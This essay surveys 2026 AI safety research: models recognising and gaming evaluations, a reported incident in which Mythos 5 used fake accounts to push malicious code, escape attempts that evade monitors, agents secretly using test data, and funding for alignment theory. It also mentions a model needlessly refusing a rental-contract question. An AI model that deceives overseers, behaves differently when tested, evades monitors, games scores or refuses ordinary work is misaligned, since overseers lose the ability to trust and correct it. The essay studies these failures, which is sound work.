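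In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside a test conducted by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

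These faults were serious but far from catastrophic, and researchers could study them afterwards. But they do not show that every dangerous fault will come with such a warning. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if alignment is close to impossible, everything might look fine until very powerful systems exist.

The second premise matters because a pass is only informative if faulty models tend to fail. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous fault and every sound model passes. If faulty models pass only a tenth of the time, a pass reduces the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If they recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, the chance falls only to about 9 percent. Repeated testing and retraining can then make matters worse, because a model can pass after retraining either because the fault is gone or because it has learned to recognise the test.

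### Models that recognise tests

In its latest results, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI finds that models often suspect they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

In an earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard to prevent. They asked four models to act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. A second AI played the users and supplied the results of the assistant's commands. The researchers found no sabotage. With reasoning switched on, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned in 17.1 percent of cases that it might be in a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did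 so in 36.3 percent.

Souly and colleagues also ran ordinary programming tasks through the same simulation and tested whether models could distinguish the results from records of real use. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the simulation itself was convincing, but the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Companies do not yet give AI many jobs in which it could do enormous damage, so when a model seems to have such a job, that is good evidence that it is being tested.

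The 96 percent result may come from quite different scenarios, so it does not establish a trend. Definitions of evaluation awareness also vary. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, counting only transcripts in which the model stated its suspicion that it was being tested. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

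A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect by giving two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
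| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both cases, which suggests some real improvement. But its cheating rate was 23 percentage points lower without the line and 46 points lower with it, so testing only with the line, which reveals the test, would have made the progress look twice as large. peralice called the work very tentative. It covers a single task, chosen because it had been revealing before, and the shortcut was obvious enough that the model might have suspected a test even without the line.

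OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar moments of real use, when an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

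Studies of test awareness seem to disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after stating that they are in a test, yet a line announcing a test did change Fable 5.2's behaviour. The difference may be that this line also revealed that behaviour was what counted.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI studied the same tendency more directly. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One set described a company whose leaders valued honesty but whose automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other set described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, although the task required editing it. 钛媒体 reports that a late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 percent of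 the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. If other models behave this way, a good test result partly measures how well the model predicted what the test rewards.

Training can also make models behave better while making them more aware of being tested. After OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, the models secretly misbehaved less often but were more aware of their situation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed the internal signals of test awareness. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the recreated attack because of better training or because they recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)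 reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### What has improved between generations

The cycle has clearly worked for some faults. AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the experts still broke every system they tested. These tests are fairly trustworthy because the experts do what a real attacker would do, whereas tests of whether a model would betray its developers have no real event to imitate.

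Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that broke into Hugging Face. He credits methods that OpenAI had long been developing, so the incident may have contributed little to the improvement.

If tests become less reliable, companies have to depend more on monitoring models in use, but that is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

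AISI tested Mythos 5.2 in simulated environments with the model's safeguards switched off. In the least protected environment, 45 percent of its attempts to break out succeeded without setting off a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. 凤凰网 notes that the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs.

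OpenAI has responded mainly by monitoring the reasoning that models write down, and by not training on that text so that training doesn't reward models for disguising it. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. He expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

### Commercial interest

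OpenAI earns money by releasing models, and its current view of safety also favors releasing them. The older view would have required it to hold products back, as it did with GPT-2. The new view could still be right, but this commercial incentive makes the company's stated reasons weaker evidence of why it changed its approach. OpenAI published its account of the change more than two years after launching ChatGPT, and Altman's 2023 statement about avoiding "one shot to get it right" scenarios, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, also came after the launch. Neither document can therefore establish that OpenAI held this belief before it had a business releasing models.

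Critics have made similar complaints about Anthropic. In a note titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak objects that the company's 2023 essay never discusses incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees would all gain by speeding up.

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and held it back for safety research until the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accuses Anthropic's leaders of letting early investors and staff believe that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

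Anthropic replies that safety research needs the most capable models. It argued in 2023 that the worst problems might appear only near human level, and that some safety methods do not work on small models. It also argued that researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to provide convincing evidence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggests that experiments could help the world decide whether to slow down. *The Checklist*, a plan for Anthropic's safety work, treats keeping up with the frontier as a condition of doing the research.

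This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for having each safety-minded company build and sell its own. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release without having built it. But outsiders depend on what companies let them see. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5, and Anthropic says ordinary customer access is not enough for retraining a model or studying its internal workings. Companies could solve much of this problem by giving outsiders deeper access, which would not require another competitor at the frontier.

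Commercial interest may also lead companies to neglect faults that customers cannot see, as John Wentworth argued. Anthropic's work on reading models' internal activity is a partial exception, since it is meant to catch a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's grant for theoretical research outside the company is another, because no current product depends on the results.

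Company leaders' statements are better evidence of what they believe when those statements could cost the company money. Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns. In the same essay, he defended directing OpenAI's research towards AI that improves itself, arguing that this was the only way for the company to stay at the frontier.

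## Why large theory grants came back while timelines were short

Some of the largest grants for theoretical safety research came in 2025 and 2026, even though donors had come to expect AGI sooner. If short timelines favour experiments, that change should have made donors less interested in theory. The people who received the biggest grant think superintelligence may be only a few years away.

### Christiano's theory for a gradual takeoff

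Paul Christiano's work was earlier evidence against the idea that a gradual takeoff favours experiments. He did more than almost anyone to popularise slow takeoff, yet he spent years on theory.

Christiano was open to experiments. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, told 80,000 Hours that Christiano and a colleague had tried that summer to train a language model on human feedback, but it didn't work yet. Christiano was already describing how people might supervise an AI by breaking its reasoning into smaller steps in ordinary language, but no model at the time was good enough to test this properly.

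Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit known mainly for theoretical work. One problem it studies is how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose an AI guards a vault and knows that a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera. If people reward answers that look right to them, the AI may learn to describe what the camera shows instead of what has happened. Researchers can examine a proposed training method on paper by trying to imagine a case where it would fail.

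In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million over two years, half as much per year as it had given MIRI in 2017. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* reproduces the funder's short description of the grant, which mentions neither timelines nor takeoff speed. The description says ARC focused on techniques that could work in existing machine-learning systems and scale to future ones. Since this was general support, some of the money may have gone to ARC's AI model-testing team, which later became METR.

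ARC therefore shows that expecting a gradual takeoff does not always lead people to favor experiments. Christiano's forecast may still have influenced what kind of theory he did. Someone who expects AGI to develop gradually out of machine learning has a reason to study how training can go wrong and less reason to study an ideal reasoner that nobody knows how to build. Buck Shlegeris's argument that companies will run many of the experiments anyway gives such a person a reason to choose theory over experiments.

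### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund grew to £27 million and received over 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

Two of the economists the fund supports, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, study how rules and incentives could keep an AI under control. They ask, for example, what developers could achieve by making an AI forget things, which is hard to do with people. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. Existing procedures can produce strong models, but which of the possible solutions they will reach is hard to predict. Silverstein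 helped develop a procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test it at a meaningful scale. The fund therefore supports some experiments as well as theory, though it supports far more theory than AI companies usually do.

The Alignment Project gives no date for AGI. It funds research mainly because it thinks today's methods are probably insufficient for tomorrow's systems. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the fund, says that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure", meaning a hard search for ways around it. Another adviser, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, makes a similar point about adversarial attacks. These arguments apply whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade.

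OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* repeats OpenAI's view that releasing systems gradually helps reveal problems early. But it says that AGI may depend on fundamental breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, and that OpenAI wants to support research that would still matter if "today's dominant methods" do not scale as expected. OpenAI thinks outside researchers are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

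OpenAI's funding of theory is a hedge against being wrong about how AGI will be built. OpenAI can expect AGI soon and spend most of its safety budget on experiments, and still think a few million dollars of theory is worth funding. If AGI needs new breakthroughs, it will probably take longer, which would give theorists more time to finish.

### Resolution and its $160 million

Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. In June 2026, he and several members of that team joined researchers from Timaeus, which studies neural networks using a mathematical theory of learning, to start a nonprofit called Sequent. They soon renamed it Resolution. In its launch post, the nonprofit set a target of 40 to 80 staff within two years and an initial budget of $100–150 million.

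Coefficient Giving then promised Resolution $160 million. Resolution describes this as a $108 million base, plus $52 million that depends on successful hiring and how much computing power it needs. A small part of the base is for grants to other researchers. The total is 320 times what Coefficient Giving gave MIRI in 2016 after a long outside review, and four times the budget of the funder's 2025 call for technical proposals. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

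Resolution's researchers plan to work on learning theory, complexity theory, using AI to supervise AI, the personalities that models acquire in training, philosophy, and agent foundations, the subject MIRI had largely given up on. They also plan to run experiments. They do not expect every area to succeed, but hope that progress in one or two will be enough.

One of their goals is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms. None exists for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to find one. It wants instead to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change real training to match those assumptions as closely as possible. Even with a correct theorem, researchers would still have to judge whether the match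 was close enough.

Irving's most likely date for full superintelligence is two to three years away, although he says it could take ten. By the reasoning in Critch's slides, that leaves far too little time for a 15-year theory programme. The founders have three main arguments for starting one anyway, which depend on rather different claims.

### Faster theory and better filters

The founders argue that AI can now do useful theoretical work, so results that once needed many years might need far fewer. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Developers can then train a model to find more proofs by rewarding each correct one, without asking people to judge them. This speedup is the founders' answer to the deadline effect, since theory that takes less time is useful even when AGI is close.

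Irving also thinks that some of the mathematics may be fairly shallow. Few people have worked on alignment theory, so basic definitions may still be undiscovered. His example is a mathematical model of an AI that relies on fast rules of thumb, as people do, instead of working everything out. He thinks researchers could make progress on such a model in six months or a year, whereas a theory that takes decades to build would be of little use to him.

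Their second argument is that AI can produce research ideas much faster than people can check them, and many will look good but be wrong. Sequent's founders, who wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", want to screen these ideas with both proofs and experiments.

Theory can serve as a second check on methods that pass experiments. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 safety methods, of which 10 work. Experiments pass all 10 good ones but also a tenth of the bad ones, so 109 methods survive and 9 percent of them work. If researchers then apply an equally strict theoretical test whose errors are unrelated, about 20 survive and half of them work. But if the theory relies on the same false assumption as the experiments, it may pass nearly all of the 99 bad methods. The founders acknowledge that their theories will be simplified, so an experiment could still add confidence even after a formal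 proof.

Neither argument depends much on takeoff speed, so a donor who expected a ten-year takeoff could accept both. They would matter less to a donor who thought experiments alone were enough, which is why the founders need a third argument, about the limits of what people can learn from existing systems.

### Evidence that stops at human level

Irving expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level. All the evidence developers have now comes from systems that people can still supervise reasonably well. Once AI can do things people cannot evaluate, its behaviour might change in ways the earlier evidence did not suggest.

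Irving explains this with the game of Go. A program trained only against one fairly weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong player. He was once a decent amateur, and says his own game got worse when he played too many weak opponents. In training on human feedback, the human judge is in the position of the weak opponent. An AI less capable than its judge usually has to do the task well to get a good mark, but a more capable one may do better by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

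Another of Irving's examples is Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, this good behaviour did not carry over, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a much more capable model would surely make the connection between racist answers and racist poems. Irving replied that recent models still make odd mistakes. For example, Claude Fable had refused to help him with a question about his rental contract, apparently because it suspected a cyberattack. This is a reason not to assume that models always apply their training sensibly, but one needless refusal is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Sparrow was also far less capable than today's models, so Reed's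 objection still seems reasonable.

The example that best fits Irving's argument is the "obfuscated arguments" problem, which affects plans in which AIs debate each other so that a human judge can find out which one is right. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea with people instead of AIs. Two debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who had not seen the problem. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but one remained. The dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that it should then be possible to point it out.

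A superintelligence could get stuck in the same way. It might be good at finding evidence for a false claim but bad at finding the flaw in that evidence, so a second copy could not expose the first. Irving says researchers still have no good solution, and that current models lose accuracy after only a couple of rounds of debate, so experiments on them can't show what would happen in the long debates that more capable systems could have.

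This example supports experiments as well as theory, though. Barnes discovered the problem by watching people argue, and theorists could then describe it mathematically, so a well-designed experiment can reveal a problem with supervising superintelligence long before anyone builds one. Irving would probably agree, since Resolution plans small experiments of this kind.

Irving's argument resembles the old case for theory under a fast takeoff. In both, researchers cannot learn what they need by experimenting on systems above human level, so they have to work it out beforehand. The old argument was that those systems would become superintelligent within days or months, leaving too little time for experiments. Irving's argument applies even if AI improves slowly and the systems exist for years, because people can no longer judge the systems' work reliably enough to get good evidence from it.

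It also differs from Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the Go program isn't hiding anything. It has learned what its training rewarded, and nobody finds out that this was the wrong thing to learn until the program meets a stronger opponent.

Companies would face some of the same difficulty in making AI more capable, since they also need to know whether its work is any good. Irving thinks they could usually recover from those mistakes. While building AlphaGo, DeepMind sometimes trained a version that looked superhuman when it played against copies of itself but then lost to a person. The developers noticed, changed something and tried again. A mistake in capability training leaves a company with a weak model that nobody wants to use, whereas a misaligned model might take over before anyone can fix it.

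Irving imagines that each generation of superhuman AI has a 20 percent chance of not working and a 20 percent chance of an alignment failure. Over five generations, a company would expect to waste one generation on a model that doesn't work. But the chance of avoiding an alignment failure in all five would be only 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The 20 percent is an illustration, and the real chance would probably vary between generations, but the example explains why trial and error could keep improving AI without making it safe.

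Takeoff speed still matters somewhat. Irving said that people could still supervise systems slightly above human level by spending more time on each answer, and a gradual takeoff would give them longer to do that. AI also surpasses people at different tasks at different times, so researchers can already study supervision on tasks where it is ahead. Reed asked whether it was encouraging that this had gone fairly well so far. Irving said he had become slightly more hopeful, but less so than most people at the AI companies. He pointed out that released models still cheat to get a reward, even though companies have tried hard to stop this.

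Irving says that he and Dario Amodei argued about this at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would continue to behave well as it became more capable. Irving was less willing to rely on that. Their disagreement predates ChatGPT and the current short timelines, so neither is likely to have adopted his view just to fit a recent forecast.

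### What Coefficient Giving has said

These are the founders' reasons, and a donor may have others. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026), which describes only its size. In a later interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that recent progress in AI had made his organisation's early bets on safety look prescient and that philanthropy can act before governments are ready, but he did not explain why it chose Resolution.

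The closest thing to an explanation is the 2025 call for technical proposals from the funder, then called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy hoped that AI assistants could do much of the fundamental research, which is very similar to Resolution's plan. It also said there was an "important and salient possibility" that no approach then under discussion would be enough to align superintelligence. But it set a high bar for entirely new approaches, so this reasoning alone would not have guaranteed $160 million in funding.

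The funder also had much more to spend. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025, and Smith reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Resolution's grant would be 8 percent of that if it all counted towards a single year. Redwood Research, which mostly does experiments, had received $36 million the previous November. A funder whose budget is growing this quickly can pay for theory without taking money from experiments, so the grant does not show that the funder now prefers theory.

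Irving's reputation and the shortage of large theory groups may also have mattered. Irving said in his interview that AI companies do hardly any theory because decades of success with experiments have led them to expect more. As early as 2016, Coefficient Giving had cited neglect as a reason to support MIRI.

### Can AI do the theory in time?

The mathematical part of the founders' bet looks better now than when they made it. Sequent's launch post cited AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers,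 had appeared. The proof was produced with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

But mathematicians had stated those problems precisely long before AI solved them, whereas alignment theorists often don't know what they should try to prove. For example, they need a definition of honesty that applies to a neural network and still captures what people care about. Sequent's founders wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI was not yet as good at it as the best human researchers. They plan to rely mostly on people for this judgement while AI proves theorems, looks for counterexamples and runs experiments.

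There is also evidence that AI can automate the kind of research that Resolution considers less informative. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents tried to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and cheating for a reward. The agents had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose training methods, try each one for about 30 minutes on one chip and use the score to decide what to try next.

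The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also improved results on a test they had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The study compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, which took the agents about six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

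The comparison favored the AI. Chen and colleagues gave each researcher up to eight hours to develop an idea but no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They therefore describe the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine. They also found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others secretly used test data.

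These results weaken the claim that theory is easier to automate than experiments. A good benchmark can give an AI automatic feedback, much as a proof checker does, and these agents used such feedback to do experimental work very cheaply. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that people already know how to measure. They contrast these faults with harder problems, such as ARC's question of how to get a model to report what it knows, where the agents would have no existing score to measure their success.

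The most detailed warning about Resolution's plan comes partly from its own founders. Irving and his co-founder Jacob Pfau helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) a month before they launched Sequent. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

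Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Deciding whether a new AI is safe to release includes many fuzzy tasks, because researchers can't give it dangerous powers and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. If people train AI on their own flawed judgements, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", from which the model might work out that it is being tested.

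They also worry about how researchers combine many results. Suppose researchers put the chance that a new AI is scheming at 50 percent, and ten AI-written papers then report evidence that it isn't. If the papers are independent and each halves the odds, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper, and the chance would still be about 33 percent. Automated research makes a shared assumption more likely because the papers may all come from copies of the same model.

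Proofs help with only part of this problem. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to decide whether the assumptions describe a real AI. If that judgement is also automated, it could contain the same hidden mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training AI on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over, or breaking hard judgements into easier ones. Neither approach is ready, and Resolution wants to study both, so the automation it needs depends partly on research it has yet to do.

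*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence about how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. It compared the models' choices between pairs of proposals with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

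The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised it to 77 percent by letting them talk, keeping only the opinions they felt strongly about, and dropping pairs with similar scores. So the test measures whether AI shares experts' confident opinions, which may not always be right. One reader of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the AI had enough time to form a considered view. All the proposals were for experiments, so the results may not apply to theory.

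Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so being good at other work does not seem to be enough to judge research well. With so few pairs, a model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so this doesn't show that they are worse judges than Fable 5. But these results give no sign that AI's judgement of research is improving as fast as its mathematics.

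How much this matters depends on how much of the work still needs human judgement. Suppose a theory programme would take 15 years without AI, and AI makes part of it ten times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does not speed up | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 2.9 years |
| 20% | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 8.3 years |

If superintelligence is three years away, the programme finishes in time only if people have to do less than about 11 percent of the work at human speed. Making the proofs 100 times as fast would not help much, because if people had to do 20 percent of the work, their part alone would take three years. Better judgement from AI would help far more, but the evidence for that ability is the weakest.

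Irving has two replies to this kind of calculation. First, if the mathematics is as shallow as he hopes, the programme would take less than 15 years. Second, Resolution could succeed without finishing the programme, by proving that some method companies rely on will fail. Irving wants AI companies to slow down now, and thinks a clear obstacle could help persuade them. Such a result might need only one good definition and one proof, but it would help only if the companies listened.
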